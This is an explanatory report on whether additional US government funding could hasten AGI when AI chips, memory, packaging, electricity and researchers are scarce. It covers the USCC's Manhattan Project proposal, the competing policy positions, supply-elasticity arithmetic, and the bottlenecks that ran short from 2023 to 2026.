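# Can extra government money speed up AGI when chips, power and researchers are scarce?

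## The question and the positions taken on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, mostly with private money. It is hard to say whether additional government money would bring AGI sooner, because advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers are all scarce, and a larger budget does not by itself create more of them.

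The question reached Congress in November 2024 through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to have the authority and funds to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the Defense Department to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that they named no sum.

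The proposal's timing is odd because private companies were already investing heavily in AI when the Commission reported, and within a year they had outspent the original Manhattan Project. In 1942, nobody was building an atomic bomb with shareholders' money. So the useful question is what one more dollar of state spending would achieve that would not have happened without it.

### How money becomes better models

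Most of the money goes into compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. A cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft (the largest are called hyperscalers) builds a data center, fills it with AI chips and connects it to a power supply. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. The cloud company then rents the machines to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Google and Meta, however, mostly own the chips that their AI laboratories use.

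OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. OpenAI ended that year with 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, equal to about a third of New York City's average electricity use. Epoch AI converts this into roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the combined peak speed of a mix of AI chips.

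An AI developer splits its compute among training, experiments and serving customers. In a training run, the developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Researchers use experiments, which are mostly smaller, to learn what is worth training at full size. Customers' payments help finance the next round of computing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and soon afterwards the company agreed to rent all of one data center and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

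Three inputs to this process are scarce.

- **Chips.** An AI chip is really an assembly. It needs a processor made on the newest manufacturing processes (leading-edge logic, most of it from the Taiwanese company TSMC), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed the processor data quickly, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. A shortage of any one part holds up the finished unit.
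- **Electricity.** The difficulty is getting a great deal of power to one place, which takes power plants, transmission lines, substations and transformers as well as fuel.
- **Researchers.** Few people have planned and run the largest training runs. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some of them enormous pay and delivered soup to them by hand.

The binding constraint is the shortage that limits the speed of progress at a given moment. While it lasts, more of the other inputs helps little. For example, a developer with a warehouse full of chips and no grid connection gains nothing from more chips.

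### Private spending beside the Manhattan Project and Apollo

In another Epoch AI analysis, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) converted the costs of the two most famous American state projects into modern money by their share of gross domestic product (GDP). This shows how large each project was relative to the economy of its day. Adjusting only for inflation would give much smaller figures, which private AI spending would exceed by even more. The table's estimates of AI investment come from Epoch AI and from the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

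| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | about $122 billion in 2025 terms | 0.4% | Berg and Ho |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | about $244 billion in 2025 terms | 0.8% | Berg and Ho |
| Large US technology companies' AI infrastructure, 2025 | about $420 billion | about 1.4% | Congressional Research Service; share by division |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 (projection) | close to $600 billion | about 2% | Congressional Research Service; share by division |
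| AI capex worldwide, 2026 (estimate) | near $1 trillion | about 3% | Epoch AI |

The worldwide figure is about eight times the Manhattan Project's peak and four times NASA's. This slightly overstates private spending, since it measures the whole world's spending against one country's economy, but the American part alone is more than twice the NASA figure. The Apollo figure is also debatable. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% of GDP. The difference is probably because Berg and Ho counted all of NASA's budget. Using the lower Apollo figure would widen the gap.

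Recent federal commitments are far smaller than private AI investment. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research across 278 projects. That is less than 1% of the AI investment projected for the United States in 2026. To match private investment, Congress would have to spend on a scale it has not approached for any single technology since Apollo.

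The comparison is limited because the Manhattan Project spent its money on one goal under one command, while AI capital spending pays for advertising systems, video generators, cloud services for ordinary customers and the products of dozens of competing developers, as well as work toward AGI.

### Total compute, the leader's share and the date of AGI

People who argue about a national project often run together three things that can move separately.

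One question is how fast the world's total stock of AI compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of the year, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Only more chips, and the buildings and power to run them, can increase the stock.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute also matters. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the compute in operation, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. A leading developer can therefore grow for a while by taking a larger share. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's stock triples. Together they hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their growth can't exceed the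 chip industry's. A government could bring about the same shift in a few months by pooling existing chips.

The date of AGI is only loosely connected to the amount of compute available. Large training runs take time to prepare. Berg and Ho mention trial runs that reduce the risk of failure at full size, and they suggest that such work is part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more human effort than the company expected. If AGI also requires a new idea, or a skilled team to carry it out, tripling the chips may move the date very little. An estimate that a project would reach a certain size of training run two years early therefore applies to AGI only if the size of training runs is what holds AGI back.

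### Four positions

The Commission believes that public money, concentrated in one programme, would speed up AGI. Its motive is rivalry with China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, warned that China's progress could shift the balance of global power. The Commission did not explain how the money would speed up development. Berg and Ho offer an explanation, though they say they are not recommending a project. They estimate that an Apollo-scale project could bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years, and that pooling resources alone could bring it forward by about one.

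Most of the gain in that estimate comes not from the extra money but from gathering chips that companies would have bought anyway and using them for one very large run. Berg and Ho observed that an Apollo-sized budget was roughly what American buyers would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware if the trend continued. They also set aside the price rises that so large a buyer would cause, which are a central part of the dispute when chips are scarce.

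Chessen and Martell also want public money, but for different things. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen works on the geopolitics of AGI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They fear that a secret military project would make the public lose trust in AI and draw the United States into a building contest with China, which is very good at large construction. By their account, China adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States does. They would prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would fund, among other things, technical approaches that companies neglect, research on safety and security, national data collections and new power plants, particularly nuclear ones. Extra public spending on these is easier to defend than buying more scarce chips, because less of it would replace private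 spending. But the results would be slower and less certain, since companies may have good reason to neglect an approach and reactors take years to build.

A second camp thinks that private capital is enough and that a state project would get in the way. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this case in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* (2024), within days of the Commission's report. Ball noticed that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the document of nearly 800 pages, and concluded that the recommendation was a trial balloon. The Commission had not said who would lead the project, whether the top companies would have to merge, who would choose among their different technical approaches if they did, or whether the many foreign citizens who work at them could stay. Other critics of a single Western project argue that research speed depends on thousands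 of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run, and that one project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competitors. Nobody has tested that judgement at this scale, and a large enough advantage in pooled compute might outweigh the disadvantage in management.

Part of Ball's case now looks wrong. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and doubted that data centers costing $100 billion would prove necessary. Companies have since built on a scale that largely removes that doubt. Yet their spending supports his wider conclusion, because it shows that private investors will pay for the buildout without help from Congress. It is less certain how long they will continue. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the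 buildout, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the canal, railway and dot-com booms each ended in a crash. Public money would matter much more after a crash than during a boom.

People who follow the supply chain tend to treat physical limits as more important than who pays. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Ball that the United States had no gigawatt data centers ready, while China could build one in about six months because it had the generating capacity and could build the substations. More money would not have removed that physical obstacle that year. Epoch AI reaches a similar view about chips. It links the tight supply of compute in 2026, and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting AI chips, to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. It calculates that once the leading companies can no longer take a larger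 share of the supply, quadrupling their compute every year would require world capex to more than double annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. On this view, public money spent on chips competes with private money for the same supply, and much of it may go into higher prices.

The last position is that a state contributes mainly through its powers, not its money. Few people hold it in a pure form, but the Commission has moved towards it. In 2024 it already wanted a priority rating alongside the money. Ball explains that this would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells and for time on the chips already in American data centers, though it could not seize them. Helberg suggested easing the rules on building data centers. In 2025 the Commission's leading recommendation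 was a single federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its proposal a year later assumes scarcity and puts American needs first. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to prove that their sales don't crowd out American needs for leading-edge wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, as Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reported.

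Suppliers object to this line of thought. ChinaTechNews' *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which SEMI, a trade association whose members include the memory makers Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, warned that government attempts to steer prices or production would make the memory shortage worse. These companies have a financial interest in the warning because they earn more when memory is expensive, but a manufacturer that expects a price cap does have less reason to build a factory. A priority rating avoids that harm because it does not control prices, but it does not increase the number of wafers, so every order that the government moves forward delays another customer's order.

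## Economic theory: extra spending on scarce inputs

Whether extra public money buys more AI chips or only raises their price depends mostly on how much suppliers can increase output when buyers pay more. Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity supplied over a stated period when the price rises by 1%. If a 1% higher price leads chipmakers to supply 1% more chips within a year, the one-year elasticity is 1. If they can't make more chips at any price, it is 0.

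### How extra spending splits between chips and prices

A common way to write supply is

Q = A·P^e

Here Q is the number of chips sold, P is the price of a chip, e is the supply elasticity, and A is a constant that covers everything else that affects supply, such as the number of factories. Buyers' total spending, S, is the price times the quantity:

S = P·Q = A·P^(1+e)

The price therefore grows in proportion to S^(1/(1+e)) and the quantity in proportion to S^(e/(1+e)). A 1% rise in spending raises the quantity by about e/(1+e) per cent, and the rest goes to higher prices. At an elasticity of 1, half of the extra spending buys more chips, compared with one-eleventh at an elasticity of 0.1.

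Suppose private companies spend a fixed $1,000 billion a year on AI chips, and a government adds $100 billion.

| Supply elasticity | Total chips | Price | Chips that private buyers get | Share of the state's chips that are additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9% | +9.1% | −8.3% | 9% |
| 1 | +4.9% | +4.9% | −4.7% | 51% |
| 3 | +7.4% | +2.4% | −2.4% | 76% |

In every row the state gets one-eleventh of the chips, because it provides one-eleventh of the money and pays the same price as everyone else. A national project would therefore look equally well equipped to the people running it, whatever the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.1, though, private buyers would have had nine-tenths of its chips if the state hadn't bought them. About $91 billion of the $100 billion would go to higher prices for chips that suppliers would have made anyway, which economists call economic rent.

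Estimates of the supply elasticity of ordinary equipment vary widely. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% US tax credit for companies buying machinery raised equipment prices by 3.5–7% for several years, and put the short-run supply elasticity at around 1. Other economists later repeated the test with revised and longer data and found much smaller price effects, or none they could detect. One estimate, based on a tax break in the early 2000s, put the elasticity between 6 and 14. At 14, about 93% of extra spending would buy more equipment.

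AI chips probably belong near the low end of that range. Goolsbee found the largest price rises for goods with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. AI chips have long backlogs, and imports can't relieve a worldwide shortage.

The formula also assumes that the price rises until demand equals supply, but TSMC allocates its wafers among customers instead. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he would like to charge four or five times as much but that customers could not survive it. A government with money but no allocation might get nothing from TSMC at first. It would have to pay someone further down the chain, such as a cloud company that already has chips to rent, and the price would rise there.

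Long-term contracts further reduce the supply that extra money can buy. Han (2026), in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity*, reported that Kioxia had committed about 50% of its capacity to long-term agreements, Micron about 60% and the two large South Korean makers about 70%. If 70% of the chips in the example were under contract at fixed prices and suppliers could make no more, the state's $100 billion would compete with $300 billion of private money for the remaining 30%. The price of those chips would rise by a third, and the state would get 7.5% of all chips instead of 9.1%.

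### If private buyers change their spending

The assumption that private spending stays at $1,000 billion is a strong one. It means that private buyers cut their chip purchases by about 1% when the price rises by 1%.

Buyers who were more sensitive to price would spend less. If they cut their purchases by 2% for each 1% rise in price, then at a supply elasticity of 0.1 private spending would fall to about $954 billion, and total chips would rise by only 0.5%. Buyers who feel they must not fall behind would spend more. If they cut purchases by only 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, their spending would rise to about $1,077 billion. The price would rise by 16% and total chips by 1.5%, so most of the extra money would still pay for the higher price. This second case may be closer to the AI market of 2026, where developers have raised their spending while rental prices climbed.

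Private spending can also change for reasons other than price. If a developer cancels a $100 billion order because the government has bought the chips for it, total spending and output do not change, which is called complete crowding out. If a public contract instead leads investors to add $100 billion of their own (crowding in), total spending reaches $1,200 billion. Output then rises by 1.7% at an elasticity of 0.1 and by 9.5% at an elasticity of 1.

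The prospect of public money can reduce private investment. An analysis of memory capacity on SemiWiki, a chip industry site, found a gap in expansion spending during the upswing of 2022. The likely reason, according to the analysis, is that memory makers were waiting for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, which was signed that August. Then prices collapsed, the companies made heavy losses, and only Samsung kept investing beyond maintenance. The motive is a guess based on the timing, but any government that announces a subsidy long before paying it runs this risk.

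### Why the answer changes between months and years

The elasticity of supply depends on the period over which it is measured. Within a few months, a chipmaker can run its existing factories harder or convert some of its machines, as TSMC is doing by converting equipment from its 5-nanometer process to its 3-nanometer one. To expand further after that, it needs new factories.

*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) gave the standard treatment of this delay. In its model, new productive capital takes several periods to build, and each stage uses up resources, but only finished capital produces anything. For a buyer in a hurry, a half-built chip factory is in some ways worse than nothing, since it takes up engineers and tools and delivers no chips. This point does not depend on the paper's further claim that construction delays help to explain booms and recessions,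 which is less secure. Altug (1985), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, estimated a very similar model and found that it left much of the variation in investment unexplained.

New chip supply takes years to arrive. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from January 2026, quotes Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years. TSMC's capital spending in 2026 would therefore add almost no output that year and a little in 2027, with most of it coming in 2028 and 2029. A wholly new manufacturing process takes five to seven years, including development, construction and the climb to full production. Memory supply also responds slowly, which Howard, in the talk *Memory in the Age of AI, Scarcity as the Default State?*, attributes to multi-year waits for tools, line conversions and new plants.

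So the table's rows can also be read as a rough timeline. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity is 0.1 in the first year, 1 after about three years and 3 in the long run. A government that keeps spending $100 billion a year would then raise total output by 0.9% at first, by 4.9% after three years and eventually by 7.4%. Output would rise this much only if suppliers expected the spending to last, because a single year's order doesn't justify building a factory.

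Elasticity also depends on how narrowly one defines the product. Manufacturers can expand output of HBM, the memory in AI chips, faster than total memory output because they can switch production from ordinary memory. According to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix has gone furthest in making this switch, at the expense of memory for other devices. Buyers of phones and computers then bear part of the cost of AI's expansion. A government that wanted AGI sooner might accept that, but each further switch leaves less ordinary production to convert.

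A chipmaker's capital budget can grow faster than the capacity it buys. In 2026 TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei gave growing demand as the main reason and higher tool prices as the second, so some of the increase pays toolmakers more for the same machines. Toolmakers and their parts suppliers each have their own supply elasticity, so higher prices can absorb some of the money at each step up the supply chain.

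### Inputs that need one another

So far a chip has been a single product with one elasticity, although its parts can't stand in for one another. The research firm TechInsights, in *The Chip Insider*, calls logic and memory "perfect complements" and traces the present shortages to that. In the extreme case, which economists call fixed proportions, the scarcest input sets the output:

Output = min(processors, memory sets, packaging slots, powered places in data centers)

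Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 processors, 80 memory sets, 90 packaging slots and 95 powered places to install chips. Only 80 complete chips can be put to work, because each needs a memory set. If a government pays for 20 more memory sets, the number of working chips rises to 90, and half of the new memory goes unused because there are no more packaging slots. If the government then funds 10 more packaging slots, the number rises only to 95, because there is no power for the rest.

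TSMC's experience in 2026 looks much like this. Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that test equipment had also run short. Even power-management chips, which factories make on decades-old processes, were scarce. He welcomed the prospect of Intel, a competitor, offering an alternative form of packaging, because customers could then use more of TSMC's wafers. This suggests that TSMC's customers could not do without the packaging step.

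Fixed proportions also make the elasticity of the whole chip much lower than a simple average of its parts would suggest. The formula is

1/e = s₁/e₁ + s₂/e₂ + …

where each s is a component's share of the total cost and each e with a number is that component's supply elasticity. Suppose that memory makes up 30% of the cost and has an elasticity of 0.1, while everything else has an elasticity of 3. The elasticity of the finished chip is then only about 0.3. If the government adds its $100 billion to the $1,000 billion of private spending, total output rises by about 2%, against 7.4% if every part had an elasticity of 3. The price of memory rises by nearly a quarter, and memory makers take in about $80 billion of the extra $100 billion, although they make less than a third of the product by value.

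Not all inputs are so rigid. A developer with too few chips can ask its researchers to find more efficient methods, and one with too few researchers can run more automated experiments. To describe such cases, economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Output = [a·X^ρ + (1−a)·Y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X and Y are the two inputs, a is the weight on X, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), is the percentage by which users change the ratio of X to Y when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the function becomes the fixed-proportions case, and as σ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes.

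To see what σ does, give compute and researchers equal weight, start with 100 units of each, and increase only the compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute doubled | Compute increased tenfold | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.2 | +17% | +19% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 1 | +41% | +216% | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is below 1, the supply of researchers caps output however much compute is added. At 0.2, doubling compute achieves nearly as much as unlimited compute would, so most of a huge public purchase of chips would be wasted unless the number of capable researchers also grew. At 1 or above, more compute keeps helping, though each addition helps less. Economists' estimates of σ conflict, and the value of a national project depends heavily on which is right.

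Substitution usually gets easier with time. Engineers can't remove memory from a chip that is already in production, but they can design its successor to use less.

### When public money does add output

Public money can still help. If a supplier builds too little for its own reasons, a government can get more capacity for its money than the table suggests.

Fear of a bust is the best-known reason suppliers are cautious about expanding. Stratechery notes that TSMC's capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT, when the cloud companies were sharply raising theirs. It argues that this caution caused today's shortage but was rational, because nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are capital costs, which don't fall when orders do. When TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, its CEO, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" and that a careless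 decision would be a disaster.

A hypothetical factory shows why this can leave the world with too few chips. There is a 60% chance that demand stays strong and the factory earns its owner $10 billion, and a 40% chance of a bust that costs the owner $16 billion. On average the owner would lose $0.4 billion, so it doesn't build. But if demand stays strong, the extra chips would also be worth $15 billion more to buyers than they pay. The factory's expected value to the owner and buyers together is therefore $8.6 billion. If a government promises to pay the owner $2 billion in a bust, the owner expects to gain $0.4 billion and builds. The promise costs the government $0.8 billion on average, which is far better value than buying chips from a factory that already runs at full capacity.

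Buyers increasingly guarantee demand to suppliers themselves. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that AI companies and cloud providers are signing memory agreements of three to five years. But each buyer would rather have its competitors pay for the spare capacity. A buyer's guarantee is also least reliable when the supplier needs it most, because a fall in demand that idles the factory may also bankrupt the buyer. A government could still pay then. This seems the strongest argument for public guarantees, and it favors them over public purchases.

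However, a guarantee has to give suppliers real additional demand. Wei said that he believes each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If rival chip designers each expect to win the same market, adding up their forecasts counts that market more than once. A public order for chips that OpenAI or Google would have bought anyway would add to this overcounting.

Suppliers might also limit output because shortages raise their profits. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the memory shortage to "deliberate supply discipline" among the major producers, who put profit ahead of volume. If so, insuring them against a bust wouldn't address their reason for holding back, and much of the insurance would become rent. Stratechery argues that TSMC's customers should help Samsung or Intel become real alternatives, so that TSMC fears losing business more than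 it fears empty factories. Wei answered that government money is "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more, and that changing suppliers takes about five years. He has an interest in saying so, but five years is consistent with the time needed to develop a process and build the factories for it.

The underinvestment argument is also weaker than it was in January 2026. TSMC has since raised its budget, added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona and started building 13 factories in Taiwan. Memory makers are spending more too, but *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix expect the shortage to outlast the new investment. Yet *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors already fear oversupply. A glut would hurt memory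 makers but give AI developers cheap memory, so a government that wants AGI quickly has reason to pay for capacity that a prudent supplier would consider excessive.

Money that a buyer commits before a factory exists can change whether someone builds it, while money that arrives afterwards mostly affects who gets the output. The effect also depends on which production step gets the money. In the example with 80 memory sets, ten more sets add ten working chips, while ten more processors add none. TSMC spends only about 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items, so a small sum at the right step could allow much more valuable output elsewhere. But TSMC already moves its own money to whichever tools are short. Government money would help only where the owner of the scarce step can't or won't expand, and the government would need to know where the next shortage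 will appear.

A crash would change the worked example a great deal. Suppose private lenders withdrew, and private spending fell from $1,000 billion to $700 billion, leaving factories partly idle. Suppliers could then increase output at little extra cost, so the short-run elasticity would be high, and $100 billion of public money would buy close to 14% more chips than private buyers were taking. It might also keep suppliers from cancelling factories they had begun. Lenders had not withdrawn by October 2026, but Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, describes a sharp fall in Asian chip shares over doubts about how AI companies would finance their plans. TSMC replied that it had checked its customers' finances and power supplies, and that demand still exceeded what it could make.

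## Supply records: what ran short from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the input that held back AI developers changed about once a year. The first was TSMC's advanced packaging. Sources disagree about the second. Some say it was electricity and finished data centers, and others say it was high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, memory and TSMC's 3-nanometer (N3) wafers were both scarce. For a few months in late 2025, OpenAI also had trouble finding suppliers who believed it could pay.

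The order of these shortages matters to a government because the scarcest input can change before Congress approves money and agencies spend it. When the USCC recommended its AGI programme in November 2024, packaging was probably the scarcest step in making an AI chip. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity over the next year without any such programme, and by then chip designers were struggling to get memory.

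### How to recognise a shortage

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected TSMC's N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can exceed the rating by getting extra wafers out of its machines and moving some production steps to other factories. But chipmakers try to keep expensive machines busy in any year, so a full factory is weak evidence of a shortage on its own.

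Rationing is better evidence, because it means that a customer with money couldn't buy the goods. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Patel says that Google asked TSMC for more wafers and learned that it could have perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Patel admits that parts of this story are his own reading of order data, but TSMC has confirmed the general picture. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that cloud companies, which are mostly customers of TSMC's customers, were asking it directly for capacity.

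Sold-out order books can overstate a shortage, because buyers who expect rationing order more than they need. Rising prices show that demand exceeds supply, but not which part of the chip is limiting production.

Several inputs can show all these signs at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes wafers, packaging and HBM as all tight since 2023. Stockpiles of processors waiting for memory, or of finished chips waiting for power, would help identify the binding constraint, but companies seldom disclose them. Epoch AI instead estimates the share of each component's world supply that goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD). If they already take nearly all of a component, they can grow only as fast as its makers expand, whereas if they take a tenth, they can outbid phone and computer makers for more. This measure is imperfect because the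 four companies' share also rises when other buyers stop buying, as happened with memory.

### Packaging in 2023 and 2024

TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, puts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't make the connections between them dense enough. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade sources. They put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By these estimates, capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

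Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. SemiAnalysis treats packaging as one of the earlier constraints of the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates begin in January 2024 and can't show how tight packaging supply was in 2023.

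Nvidia's sales are consistent with packaging having limited the growth of chip supply. Its data center revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024 to $115.3 billion the following year, according to Epoch AI. That increase, about 2.4 times, is close to the growth in packaging capacity over the same months. Prices and product mix also affect revenue, so the match may be partly coincidence.

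Some disagreement about dates comes from the delays between stages of production. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. A packaging shortage in October therefore limits chip sales in December and affects data centers later still.

### Power and data centers in 2024 and 2025

The main source for this phase is SemiAnalysis, which sells data on data center construction. In 2024 Patel said that the United States had no gigawatt data centers ready. In the 2026 interview, the host named power as the bottleneck of 2025, and Patel agreed that packaging, power and data centers had been the limits before chips became the limit again.

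Epoch AI's component data cover only the chip, so they can't confirm or refute this, but its estimates of total compute allow a rough check. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 4 to 8 million were not yet running. If the total tripled during 2025 and sales grew at about 2.5 times a year, suppliers sold about 4.5 million in the last quarter of the year and about 8 million in the last two quarters. The chips not yet running therefore represent a delay of roughly three to six months between sale and use, some of which is ordinary shipping and installation. A severe, industry-wide shortage of powered buildings should have left more chips idle.

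Shortages varied widely between companies. According to Patel, Google had spare data center space and filled some of it with Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough of its own chips made. Yet in early 2026 Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were late with some of the capacity they had promised. The largest sites still grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's biggest AI data center had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

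By October 2026 chipmakers were giving reassuring accounts of the power supply. Staff whom TSMC had sent to check American data centers reported favorably. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reported that SK Hynix expected the power capacity secured by cloud companies to more than double in 2027, while their capital spending grew by over 60%. Both companies sell chips, so they have an interest in convincing investors that their customers will have enough power to run them. The physical work of connecting new sites to the grid remained slow.

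### Memory in 2025

The four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to nearly 100% in the second half, according to Epoch AI. Part of the jump came from the loss of other buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed that market. This freed memory for American designers, so memory tightened more slowly in early 2025 than their rising share suggests.

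Demand soon caught up. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in its earlier H200, so a designer needs about twice the memory even if it sells the same number of chips. The four designers' total spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. All three HBM makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) effectively sold out. Large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns.

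Memory became harder to get, but it did not simply replace packaging as the bottleneck, because packaging was still tight. In March 2026, Epoch AI named both as the bottlenecks of 2025, because the four designers had used over 90% of each and only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Two months later, it described packaging as easing during 2025, with the designers' share down to 80–85%. In October 2025, however, TSMC's managers called both wafer and packaging capacity very tight, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls.

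| Period | Epoch AI's component data | Chiam and colleagues and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No quarterly estimates | Packaging |
| 2024 | Packaging, worst late in the year | Packaging, with power becoming a problem |
| 2025 | Packaging at first, then HBM | Power and data centers |
| 2026 | HBM, with processor wafers getting scarcer | N3 wafers and memory |

The two accounts differ most on 2025, but both may be right, because chip designers were short of memory that year and cloud companies buying the chips were short of places to install them.

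### N3 wafers and memory in 2026

Through 2025, AI chip designers could get more processor wafers by taking them from makers of phones and computers. That became much harder in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all needed N3, the process Apple and others were already using for phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

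They also calculated that if TSMC moved 5% of its 2026 smartphone N3 wafers to AI, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin processors, and that moving 25% would yield about 700,000. But each of those processors would need memory. A 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM, the general type of memory that includes HBM, equal to only about 3% of world demand, so a weak phone market would help much less with memory than with wafers.

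TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it made an exception for N3. By October 2026 TSMC planned four new N3 factories:

| Location | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (added in October 2026) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

Until the first of them opens, extra N3 wafers have to come from converting 5-nanometer machines and raising productivity. These methods have already added many wafers. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. N3 revenue grew by roughly 60% in those nine months, though higher prices may explain part of that.

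Supply still fell short of demand. Wei said in October that the gap was large and that he couldn't tell whether it was widening or narrowing, because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

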